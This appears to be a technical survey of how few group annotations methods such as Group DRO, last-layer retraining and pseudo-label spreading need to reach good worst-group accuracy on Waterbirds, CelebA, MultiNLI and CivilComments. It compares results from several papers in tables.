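# How few group annotations suffice for worst-group robustness

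## What is a group annotation, and what is it used for?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a few answers, such as "landbird" or "waterbird" for a photograph of a bird. Its developers usually judge it by its average accuracy on test data, but a high average can hide a failure on a small part of that data. Many methods for preventing such failures, which are studied in research on group robustness, require information about which part of the data each example belongs to. A group annotation provides this information by recording a property of the example, such as the background of the photograph, alongside its class label ("waterbird"). People have to make these annotations, which is expensive for a large training set.

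### How a classifier comes to rely on the background

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forest or open water. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. The bird is the core feature, and the background is a spurious attribute because it correlates with the class in the training data but does not determine it.

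Standard training, known in the literature as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over all *n* training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i, y_i;\theta)$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* is its class label, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The formula does not include the background. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, and the 240 exceptions carry only a twentieth of the weight in the average. Backgrounds are also easier to learn than the shapes of birds. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), explains that a model under standard training will favour an attribute that correlates strongly with the class and is easier to learn than the class itself.

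A large network can memorise the exceptions. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) show this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, using a small artificial problem with one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. They made the spurious feature four times as large as the core feature so that the model learned it sooner. With standard training, the model separated most examples by the spurious feature and fitted the rest using chance patterns in the noise, which don't help on new data. When the researchers discarded examples until all groups were the same size, the model used the core feature instead.

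Real networks behave similarly. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions. Its accuracy on test images was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the kind of image it handled worst.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A group is the set of examples that share a class label *y* and a value *a* of the spurious attribute. For example, two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Terms vary between papers. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call *a* the "confounder label" and the pair (*y*, *a*) the "group label". If the class labels already exist, annotating groups only requires recording *a*.

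Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the accuracies that a classifier *f* reaches on the separate groups 𝒢:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f)=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;P\big(f(x)=y \mid (x,y)\text{ belongs to }g\big)$$

After standard training on Waterbirds, a network in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land, 96.3% of waterbirds on water, 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy was therefore 72.6%, while its average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, was 97.3%.

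### Group DRO, the usual oracle

If every training example has a group annotation, training can aim at the worst group directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the overall average with the highest of the group averages, where *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of training examples in group *g*:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,\in\, g}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

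The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps one weight per group, and the weights sum to one. At each step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and rescales all the weights. It then updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. A group with a high loss gains weight and has more influence on the parameters, until its loss falls and another group becomes the most influential. An earlier version picked the single worst group at every step, and training was less stable.

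The Group DRO objective alone does not help a network that can memorise its training set. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss is close to zero in all groups, so there is no worst group to prioritise. With default settings, Group DRO and standard training both scored 41.1% on the worst group of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, which stopped the network from fitting every example, Group DRO scored 86.7% and standard training scored 37.8%. After a wider search over settings, Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for standard training, and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 47.8%. The search used worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training, so these results also depend on group annotations in the validation set.

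Liu and colleagues call Group DRO an oracle because it uses group annotations on the training data, and they treat its accuracy as an upper bound for methods that lack them. That accuracy is more useful as a reference point than as a bound. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues got 89.1% by discarding examples until the groups were equal in size and 87.1% with Group DRO, a difference within the error bars. Results also vary between studies, and those reported for Group DRO on Waterbirds include both 91.4% and 78.6%. The lower figure appears in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which took it from an earlier benchmark. Standard training ranges from 57.3% in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) to 85.5% in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues. A claim that some number of annotations "comes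 within two points of the oracle" is therefore meaningful only if both figures come from the same experiment.

### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets. In Waterbirds the class is the kind of bird, and the spurious attribute is the background. In CelebA the class is whether the person's hair is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. In CivilComments the class is whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious attribute is whether it mentions a demographic identity such as a religion. In MultiNLI the class is whether the second sentence of a pair contradicts the first, follows from it (entailment) or does neither (neutral), and the spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word. The group counts below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023),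 with one correction.

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| | landbird, water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| | waterbird, land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| | waterbird, water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| | *all* | *4,795* | *1,199* | *5,794* |
| CelebA | not blond, female | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| | not blond, male | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
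| | blond, female | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| | blond, male | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| | *all* | *162,770* | *19,867* | *19,962* |
| CivilComments | not toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 25,159 | 74,780 |
| | not toxic, identity | 90,337 | 14,966 | 43,778 |
| | toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 2,111 | 6,455 |
| | toxic, identity | 17,784 | 2,944 | 8,769 |
| | *all* | *269,038* | *45,180* | *133,782* |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 22,814 | 34,597 |
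| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 4,634 | 6,655 |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 26,949 | 40,496 |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 613 | 886 |
| | neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 26,655 | 39,930 |
| | neutral, negation | 1,992 | 797 | 1,148 |
| | *all* | *206,175* | *82,462* | *123,712* |

The correction is to the number of landbirds on each background in the Waterbirds test set. LaBonte and colleagues print 2,225, but the number must be 2,255 to match the total of 5,794 in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

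The smallest group can make up only about 1% of the images. Waterbirds has 56 images of waterbirds on land among its 4,795 training images (1.2%), and CelebA has 182 images of blond men among its 19,867 validation images (0.9%).

Waterbirds is also the only one of the four whose validation set is balanced within each class. Half of its validation waterbirds stand on land, compared with 5% of its training waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set to measure the rare groups reliably, and warned that tuning would be harder and noisier on a skewed one. This balance makes annotation look like less work. Finding ten waterbirds on land by going through the waterbirds in random order and recording their backgrounds takes about 20 images in the validation set, but nearly 200 in the training set.

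Some group labels take much more work to produce than others. In Waterbirds, the backgrounds are known because the researchers pasted them in. In MultiNLI, a program can find the attribute by searching the second sentence for "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". In CivilComments, a person has to mark every identity that a comment mentions. Most studies of small annotation budgets hide labels that the benchmark already has, so they measure how many annotations a method needs but not how much work each one would take.

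Liu and colleagues evaluate on a second version of CivilComments, which has sixteen overlapping groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracies on the two versions are not comparable. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another, and they advise practitioners to rely on the benchmark most like their own problem.

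### Three uses of an annotation

The most direct use of group annotations is in training. Group DRO requires an annotation for every training example. Deep feature reweighting needs far fewer because it refits only the last layer of a trained network, using a small group-balanced set.

A small number of annotations can also serve to infer the missing ones. The researcher fits a model that predicts the spurious attribute, applies it to the remaining data, and then treats the predictions (pseudo-labels) as if a person had supplied them. In *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, the researchers annotated 10 examples per group by hand, 40 in all on Waterbirds, and estimated the attribute for the remaining training and validation images. The estimates reached an AUC of 95.4% there, and 80.9% on ISIC 2020, a set of skin images. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random example with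 the attribute above a random one without it; guessing gives 50%.)

Group annotations are also used for model selection, which is easy to overlook. Every method has settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty or when to stop training, and people usually choose them by comparing candidate models' worst-group accuracy on a validation set. That comparison requires group annotations even if training used none.

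The accuracy of Just Train Twice, a method by Liu and colleagues, can depend heavily on group annotations in the validation set. The method trains a first network briefly, collects the training examples that network gets wrong, and trains a second network on data that repeats those examples many times. Neither network trains on group annotations, but the researchers used a validation set with group annotations to choose the length of the first run and the number of repeats. The method then reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% and 40.6%.

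Idrissi and colleagues found the same dependence in all seven methods they compared, including standard training. Selecting models by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, averaged over the four benchmarks. Group annotations in the training set helped much less. The best method that used them averaged 80.5%, and the best method without them averaged 76.2%.

So "no group labels" in a paper often means none for training. The full title of *Just Train Twice* accurately says "without Training Group Information", but a reader can easily miss the word "Training". Classifications of methods can also hide how annotations are used. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts its baselines into group-supervised, validation-group-supervised and unsupervised. It puts both Just Train Twice and deep feature reweighting in the second category, although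 Just Train Twice only tunes on the validation annotations and deep feature reweighting fits its last layer to them. Park and colleagues separate those two methods. They also list methods, including standard training, that use no annotations for training or validation, yet in their experiments they picked the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, which requires group annotations. Some methods do use no group annotations at all. On Waterbirds, a recent one by Kumar reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 57.3% for standard training and 85.8% for rebalancing by the true group labels.

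### How to count annotations

The annotation budget should include every example whose spurious attribute someone had to record. The examples a method finally trains on can be a small fraction of that. For CelebA, the balanced set that LaBonte and colleagues describe for deep feature reweighting has 92 images from each group, 368 in total. The original procedure draws such a set from half of the validation set, about 9,900 annotated images, and uses the other half, also annotated, for tuning, so the budget is 19,867 images.

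Percentages should be reported with the number of examples, because validation sets differ greatly in size. A tenth of the validation set is about 120 images for Waterbirds and about 8,250 sentence pairs for MultiNLI.

Group annotations are also counted separately from class labels. One method that LaBonte and colleagues propose requests as few as 20 labels from the held-out data, and these are class labels. Its group annotations are those in the half of the validation set used to tune it, about 600 images for Waterbirds. Test-set annotations are counted separately too, because they are used to measure a model, not to improve it. The benchmarks supply them, but a practitioner who wants to know a model's worst-group accuracy on new data has to collect them as well.

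## How far does retraining the last layer on a small balanced set go?

Deep feature reweighting uses group annotations only after training, to refit the network's last layer, which turns features into a prediction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this nearly matched or exceeded Group DRO on three of the four benchmarks.

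### The procedure

The image network in these experiments, a ResNet-50, turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, its features. A final linear layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Deep feature reweighting keeps the features and replaces the weights:

1. Train the whole network on the training set with standard training. This step needs no group annotations.
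2. Run the held-out examples through the network and save their features.
3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Rescale the features to mean zero and standard deviation one, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from them, with an L1 penalty on the weights.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, and average the ten sets of weights.

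For two classes, coded as *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, the fit on the balanced subset *S<sub>k</sub>* solves

$$\min_{w,b}\;\|w\|_1 + C\sum_{i\in S_k}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i+b)}\right)$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the feature vector of example *i*, *w* is the weight vector and *b* is a constant. The L1 penalty ‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and a smaller *C* strengthens it. *C* is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values between 0.01 and 1, fitting on half of the validation set and comparing worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted on the whole validation set with the best value.

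Averaging helps because every draw contains the same examples from the smallest group but different examples from the other groups. On CelebA, a single fit reached a worst-group accuracy of about 85%, and the average of three fits reached 88.6%.

### Results on the benchmarks

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets. CivilComments is the version with sixteen overlapping groups.

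| Dataset | Standard training | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 92.9 (94.2) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.3 (91.3) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 74.7 (82.1) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 70.1 (87.2) | 69.9 (88.9) |

On CelebA, retraining the last layer recovers 41.4 of the 42.0 points that separate standard training from Group DRO. On MultiNLI it recovers 8.8 of 11.8. Retraining also lowers average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points.

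Kirichenko and colleagues give no error bars for Group DRO, and the Group DRO figures for MultiNLI are identical to those Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019, so at least part of the comparison appears to be between separate experiments. Differences of about a point are therefore too small to rank the methods. The three-point shortfall on MultiNLI is harder to dismiss, since deep feature reweighting varied by only 0.7 points between runs there. Equal group sizes may be the wrong target for that dataset. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. They explain this by citing *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), which found that the best mixture for MultiNLI contains more of the majority groups.

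Retraining the last layer can work well even when the first network does poorly on the worst group. With one choice of training settings, standard training reached 24.1% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, and retraining the last layer of that network raised this to 88.0%.

The method also works on medical images, though less completely. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests it on photographs of malignant and benign skin lesions, where the spurious attribute is a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Nearly half of the benign training images had a patch and none of the malignant ones did, so the researchers pasted patches onto malignant images to create the missing group. Their balanced validation set had 240 images, 60 per group. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%,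 but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, making these the new worst group. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by 13 points. The 21-point gain that Le and colleagues emphasise is for the group that was worst before retraining.

### What each fit uses and what it costs to annotate

The CelebA validation set contains 182 blond men, so each final fit uses 182 images from each of the four groups, or 728 in total. LaBonte and colleagues report 92 per group, which corresponds to the half of the validation set that Kirichenko and colleagues used while tuning *C*. Finding the 728 images required a validation set with 19,867 annotations, about 27 for every image in a fit.

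Averaging the ten fits uses some of the remaining annotations. Every fit includes the same 182 blond men, but together the fits can draw up to 1,820 different images from each of the other three groups, for a total of at most 5,642. More than 14,000 annotated images do not enter any final fit, although they help to choose *C*.

Much of this annotation work comes from ignoring class when choosing which images to annotate. The validation set has 3,056 images of blond people, and annotating gender in all of them would find every blond man. About 400 of the other images would then supply enough non-blond men and women. A single fit would need roughly 3,450 annotations instead of 19,867, before any tuning.

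The fraction of the validation set used in each fit is very different on the other datasets. Each Waterbirds fit uses 4 × 133 = 532 of 1,199 validation images, or 44%. Each MultiNLI fit uses 6 × 613 = 3,678 of 82,462 sentence pairs, or 4.5%. Waterbirds appears to need few annotations because its validation set is balanced. Delzer and Bender object that many of the original evaluations used validation sets with plenty of minority examples, which makes tuning easier than it would be in a field such as medicine, where data are scarce and the correlation persists in the validation set.

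### Why the old features are good enough

Retraining the last layer can only work if the features already describe the bird and not just the background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then evaluating them on ordinary test images and on images with the background replaced by plain grey.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
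|---|---:|---:|
| Backgrounds balanced | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network trained without a single minority example. It failed on most ordinary images from the worst group, yet without a background to mislead it, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. (On grey images the groups differ only in the kind of bird, so the two columns do not measure quite the same thing.)

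Both results can hold at once because the network processed the bird and the background almost independently and added them at the end. Its score for an ordinary Waterbirds image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Standard training had given the background too much weight in that sum, and new weights in the last layer can correct this.

Retraining also worked on networks that had no minority examples in their training data. The researchers removed the minority groups before training the features, then used the removed examples to help retrain the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds, from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA and from 8.4% to 66.5% on CivilComments. If this holds elsewhere, a developer can use all the group annotations for retraining the last layer. However, these networks were pretrained on large general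 datasets, and Waterbirds results are much worse without pretraining.

The same researchers found a limit to this explanation. They built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the spurious feature and a harder-to-classify object in the bottom half as the core feature. When the two halves always agreed in training, networks scored 0% on the worst group. For some objects, a last layer fitted to balanced data still recovered the core feature well. When the object was a photographed car or truck, however, the refitted last layer did no better than one fitted to the features of a network trained only on the digits, so there was no sign that the original network had learned anything specific about cars and trucks. When the correlation between the halves was 95% or 99% instead of 100%, the features did contain this information.

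A second limit is that one feature can respond to both the core and the spurious part of an image. Le and colleagues found some features in their skin-lesion network that responded only to the lesion and others that responded only to the patch. Retraining could keep the lesion features and discard the patch features. But it also kept some features that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

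In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) measured the effect of such mixing. In images made of a digit and a photograph, they replaced the photograph with one from another image and recorded how much the network's output changed. They did the same with the digit and calculated the photograph's share of the total change. The share was 69.9% after standard training and 81.6% after deep feature reweighting, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on data without the spurious correlation.

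They trace the mixing to global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image before the last layer. A feature that responds to the digit in one place and the photograph in another becomes a single number, and the last layer can only weight that number as a whole. Chew and Wang replaced the average with a small module that learns which positions to emphasise, and trained it together with the last layer on the same balanced set. The photograph's share rose to 95.2%. Across six datasets, accuracy on minority groups was 1.2 to 4.0 points higher than with deep feature reweighting, with no additional annotations. Some of the remaining error therefore comes from the features the last layer receives, and more annotations for retraining that layer would not remove it.

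### How a few hundred examples can fit 2,048 weights

Each Waterbirds fit determines 2,048 weights from 532 images. With so few images, many sets of weights can classify all of them correctly, including some that rely on accidental patterns. The L1 penalty narrows the choice because a feature keeps a non-zero weight only if that weight reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA, where each fit has more images.

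In Le and colleagues' experiments, the retrained layer had a weight of exactly zero for 65% of the features on Waterbirds and 96% on the skin images. That left about 700 features in use on Waterbirds and about 80 on the skin images, where the balanced set was less than half the size of the Waterbirds one.

On Waterbirds, retraining only the last layer worked better than retraining more of the network. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained different portions of the network from scratch on the balanced validation data, and worst-group accuracy was 93.1% for the last layer, 90.7% for the last block of layers and 35.6% for the whole network. A few hundred images are far too few to learn features from, though they can be enough to correct how a network weights the features it already has.

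The balancing method also matters. Instead of discarding examples, one can keep them all and sample the rare group more often. On CelebA, this means drawing each blond man about 47 times as often as each non-blond woman. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer this way, it reached 67.7% on CelebA and 89.2% on Waterbirds. Those runs also used a different fitting procedure, so the sampling may not account for the whole difference. But Hill and colleagues found that discarding examples worked better on CelebA than sampling the rare group more often or weighting it more heavily, however they had trained the first network.

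### Why the examples must be held out

It would be cheaper to draw the balanced set from the training data, which often contain more minority examples. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this, and worst-group accuracy was lower on all four benchmarks:

| Dataset | Last layer refitted on training data | Last layer refitted on held-out data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 90.2% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 80.7% | 88.3% |
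| MultiNLI | 71.5% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 58.0% | 70.1% |

The CelebA result is the most informative for setting an annotation budget. The 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set, which the model had not seen in training, helped more than the 1,387 in the training set. The comparison is less clean on Waterbirds, because the validation set also has more waterbirds on land than the training set (133, compared with 56).

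The reason is that the network memorises its training examples. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trained a network on 70% of the Waterbirds training set. The network correctly classified all 38 waterbirds on land in that 70%, but only 8 of the 18 in the remaining 30%. Memorised examples get features that make them easy to classify, and new examples from the same group do not. A last layer fitted to memorised examples therefore learns from features that are distributed differently from those of new examples.

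This also explains an odd result on CelebA. Refitting the last layer on training data gave 80.7% when the network had already trained on the blond men, and 89.0% when Kirichenko and colleagues had kept them out of the first stage. Removing the rare group from feature training improved the final classifier for that group because the network had not already trained on those examples when the last layer was refit.

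Fresh examples alone are not sufficient, because the held-out set must also be better balanced than the training set. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both sets while keeping the total number of examples fixed, and only under that condition did retraining the last layer improve substantially over standard training on all the data. They had first suspected that retraining helps because the training features of each class shrink towards a single point while held-out features do not, but they measured no such collapse within the usual length of training. The group annotations provide the balance, although balancing the classes alone, which needs no group annotations, can provide part of it.

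### Classifier retraining on independent splits

Nguyen and colleagues also refit the last layer on held-out examples, but they use Group DRO, so they do not have to discard any examples. Confining Group DRO to one layer also makes it less prone to overfitting. When they annotated 30% of the training set and applied Group DRO to the last layer, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. Applying it to the whole network with the same annotations gave 79.8% and 78.3%.

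Using half of the validation set's annotations for retraining and half for model selection, the method reached 90.9% on Waterbirds, 88.5% on CelebA, 77.4% on MultiNLI and 70.3% on CivilComments. These results are close to those of deep feature reweighting, though two points lower on Waterbirds and almost three points higher on MultiNLI. The gain on MultiNLI fits the finding that equal groups are not the best mixture for that dataset, since Group DRO does not weight the groups equally.

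Nguyen and colleagues conclude that annotating 30% of the training data can be enough to match or exceed Group DRO with all of it annotated, "modulo validation". That is a large qualification, because on CelebA model selection used 19,867 annotations from the validation set on top of the 48,831 training images that make up the 30%.

Their experiments with parts of the validation set come much closer to a small budget. They used every available annotation for retraining and chose between candidates by worst-group accuracy on those same examples, so they needed no separate annotated set. The counts below follow from the size of each validation set, and those for the smallest group are approximate.

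| Share annotated | Waterbirds: images (smallest group) | Worst-group accuracy | CelebA: images (smallest group) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1,199 (133) | 90.8% | 19,867 (182) | 90.6% |
| 20% | 240 (27) | 90.0% | 3,973 (36) | 90.1% |
| 10% | 120 (13) | 90.0% | 1,987 (18) | 89.4% |
| 5% | 60 (7) | 88.8% | 993 (9) | 88.9% |

Cutting the annotations by a factor of 20 lowered worst-group accuracy by about two points on each dataset. The same researchers measured 69.8% on Waterbirds and 44.4% on CelebA with standard training, so about seven waterbirds on land and nine blond men were enough for most of the improvement.

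These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. They have no error bars, although the result must depend on which seven or nine examples are drawn. Nguyen and colleagues also had to tune the method more heavily for these small sets, and they chose settings similar to those of Sagawa and colleagues, who found theirs using a fully annotated validation set.

The Waterbirds figures also depend on the balanced validation set. When the annotated images came from the training set instead, 5% of it (about 240 images) was too little to run the experiment, because the sample might contain no examples of a minority group. With 10% (about 480 images, of which five or six would be waterbirds on land), worst-group accuracy was 83.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points over three runs. That is five points lower than with the 60 validation images, despite eight times as many annotations.

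## How few labels are enough if they are spread to the rest of the training data?

Deep feature reweighting leaves the training set without group annotations. Another option is to predict them from a small number of real ones and then run Group DRO on these pseudo-labels. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to come within two points of fully annotated Group DRO on CelebA, with 993 annotated images, 8 of which showed blond men.

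### How Spread Spurious Attribute works

The annotated images come from the validation set. The researchers use half of them to train the attribute predictor and the other half to tune it. The predictor also learns from the training images, which have class labels but no attribute labels. The researchers divide these training images into three parts and train three predictors, each of which learns from two parts and labels the third.

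The loss for each predictor has two terms:

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{(x,a)\in L}-\log \hat p(a\mid x)\;+\;\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_{a}\hat p(a\mid x)\ge\tau\Big\}\big(-\log \hat p(\hat a(x)\mid x)\big)$$

Here *L* is the set of annotated images, *U* is the set of unannotated images, p̂(*a* | *x*) is the predicted probability of attribute value *a*, and *â*(*x*) is the most probable value. The first term is ordinary supervised training. The second adds predictions whose probability is at least τ as training examples, treating them as correct.

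If τ is the same for all groups, the majority groups dominate. The predictor sees them more often and becomes confident about them sooner, which adds still more of their images to the training. Nam and colleagues therefore give each group its own threshold. They fix it at 0.95 for the group with the fewest annotated images, and for every other group *g* they choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

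$$|L_g|+|U_g(\tau_g)|\;\le\;|L_{\min}|+|U_{\min}(0.95)|$$

where *U<sub>g</sub>*(τ) contains the unannotated images that the predictor places in group *g* with a probability of at least τ. Each group then contributes about as many images as the smallest one. The table shows the effect on CelebA with 5% of the validation set annotated.

| | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men | Blond men's share |
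|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Annotated images for training | 213 | 206 | 71 | 4 | 0.8% |
| Unannotated images, true groups | 47,750 | 44,617 | 15,240 | 906 | 0.8% |
| Pseudo-labels used, fixed threshold | 45,897 | 43,201 | 15,344 | 712 | 0.7% |
| Pseudo-labels used, group-wise thresholds | 501 | 528 | 681 | 716 | 29.5% |

With the fixed threshold, the predictor learned from 15,344 examples labeled as blond women, although the data contain only 15,240. At least 104 of the labeled examples must have been men, and training on their incorrect labels reinforced the mistake.

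Group-wise thresholds raised the predictor's accuracy on blond men from 67.8% to 75.7% at this budget, and from 76.4% to 83.6% with 10% of the validation set annotated. Dividing the training set into parts also helped, because no predictor labeled images it had already trained on using its own predictions as labels. Without the division, accuracy was 71.7% at this budget and 76.3% with 10% annotated.

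After training, the predictors label every training image, even those they are uncertain about, and Group DRO trains the final classifier on the labeled images. The annotated images are used again to select that classifier.

### Results at smaller budgets

The table gives Nam and colleagues' worst-group accuracy for different shares of the validation set. It also gives results from Nguyen and colleagues, who used the same shares to refit only the last layer with Group DRO.

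| Share annotated | Waterbirds, spread labels | Waterbirds, last layer | CelebA, spread labels | CelebA, last layer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 89.0% | 90.8% | 89.8% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 88.9% | 90.1% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.4% |
| 5% | 87.1% | 88.8% | 86.7% | 88.9% |

In Nam and colleagues' experiments, Group DRO with all training annotations reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA, so a tenth of the validation annotations was enough to match it. On Waterbirds, that is about 120 images. Only 58 of them trained the predictor, including 6 from the worst group. The 5% budget on CelebA included only four blond men to train the predictor and four to tune it.

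Labeling 5% of the validation set was also enough on the language datasets. Worst-group accuracy was 76.5% on MultiNLI, compared with 76.6% for Group DRO, and 69.5% on CivilComments, compared with 69.1%. But that 5% is still 4,123 sentence pairs for MultiNLI and about 2,260 comments for CivilComments.

The image budgets don't count the labels used to tune the final classifier's learning rate and penalty strength. Nam and colleagues took these settings from Liu and colleagues, who had tuned them with a fully annotated validation set. Someone starting on a new dataset would have to find them with the small annotated set alone.

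Last-layer retraining did better than spreading the labels in seven of the eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. The experiments were separate and the last-layer results have no error bars, so the comparisons don't establish that it is better. But they give little reason to expect higher accuracy from spreading the labels, which also takes more computation. On Waterbirds, each of the three predictors took three hours on one graphics card, and Group DRO then took another 2.3 hours.

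### Is the attribute easier to learn than the class?

Spreading labels makes most sense if a few images are enough to learn the attribute but too few to learn the class. Results in *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) allow a rough test of this. The BARACK method also predicts the missing group labels and then runs Group DRO, but its basic version trains the predictor only on annotated images and gives it the class label as an input. For comparison, the paper trains a classifier with Group DRO on only those annotated images.

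The experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA and two datasets without a spurious attribute, U-MNIST and U-CIFAR10. In U-MNIST the class is whether a handwritten digit is below five, and the groups are the ten digits. In U-CIFAR10 the class is animal or vehicle, and the groups are ten kinds of animal and vehicle. One group in each of these two datasets is rare. The table gives accuracy on the worst group with 32 annotated training images per group.

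| Dataset | Predicting the group | Predicting the class from the same images | BARACK's final classifier | Group DRO, all annotations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 91.5% | 86.9% | 89.6% | 90.9% |
| CelebA | 85.9% | 76.6% | 83.8% | 89.3% |
| U-MNIST | 87.7% | 85.4% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| U-CIFAR10 | 67.9% | 88.6% | 94.5% | 97.0% |

On the two datasets with a spurious attribute, the group was easier to predict than the class, by 5 and 9 points. This is partly because the group predictor is given the class label, so it only has to recognise the background or the gender. When Sohoni and colleagues withheld the class label from the group predictor, the final classifier's worst-group accuracy fell on all four datasets, often by 10 points or more.

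But an easily predicted attribute only partly explains the method's success. On U-CIFAR10, the predictor was wrong about nearly a third of the images in its worst group, yet the method beat Group DRO trained on the annotated images by 6 points. The final classifier can learn from the class labels of the whole training set, even when many of the group labels are wrong.

BARACK's results at other budgets were less even:

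| Annotated training images per group | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 83.0% ± 5.9 | 81.1% ± 3.2 |
| 16 | 86.9% ± 2.3 | 83.0% ± 4.1 |
| 32 | 89.6% ± 0.9 | 83.8% ± 2.7 |
| 64 | – | 84.3% ± 2.0 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over ten draws of the annotated images. With eight per group, much depended on which eight they were. (Waterbirds has no result for 64 because its training set contains only 56 waterbirds on land.)

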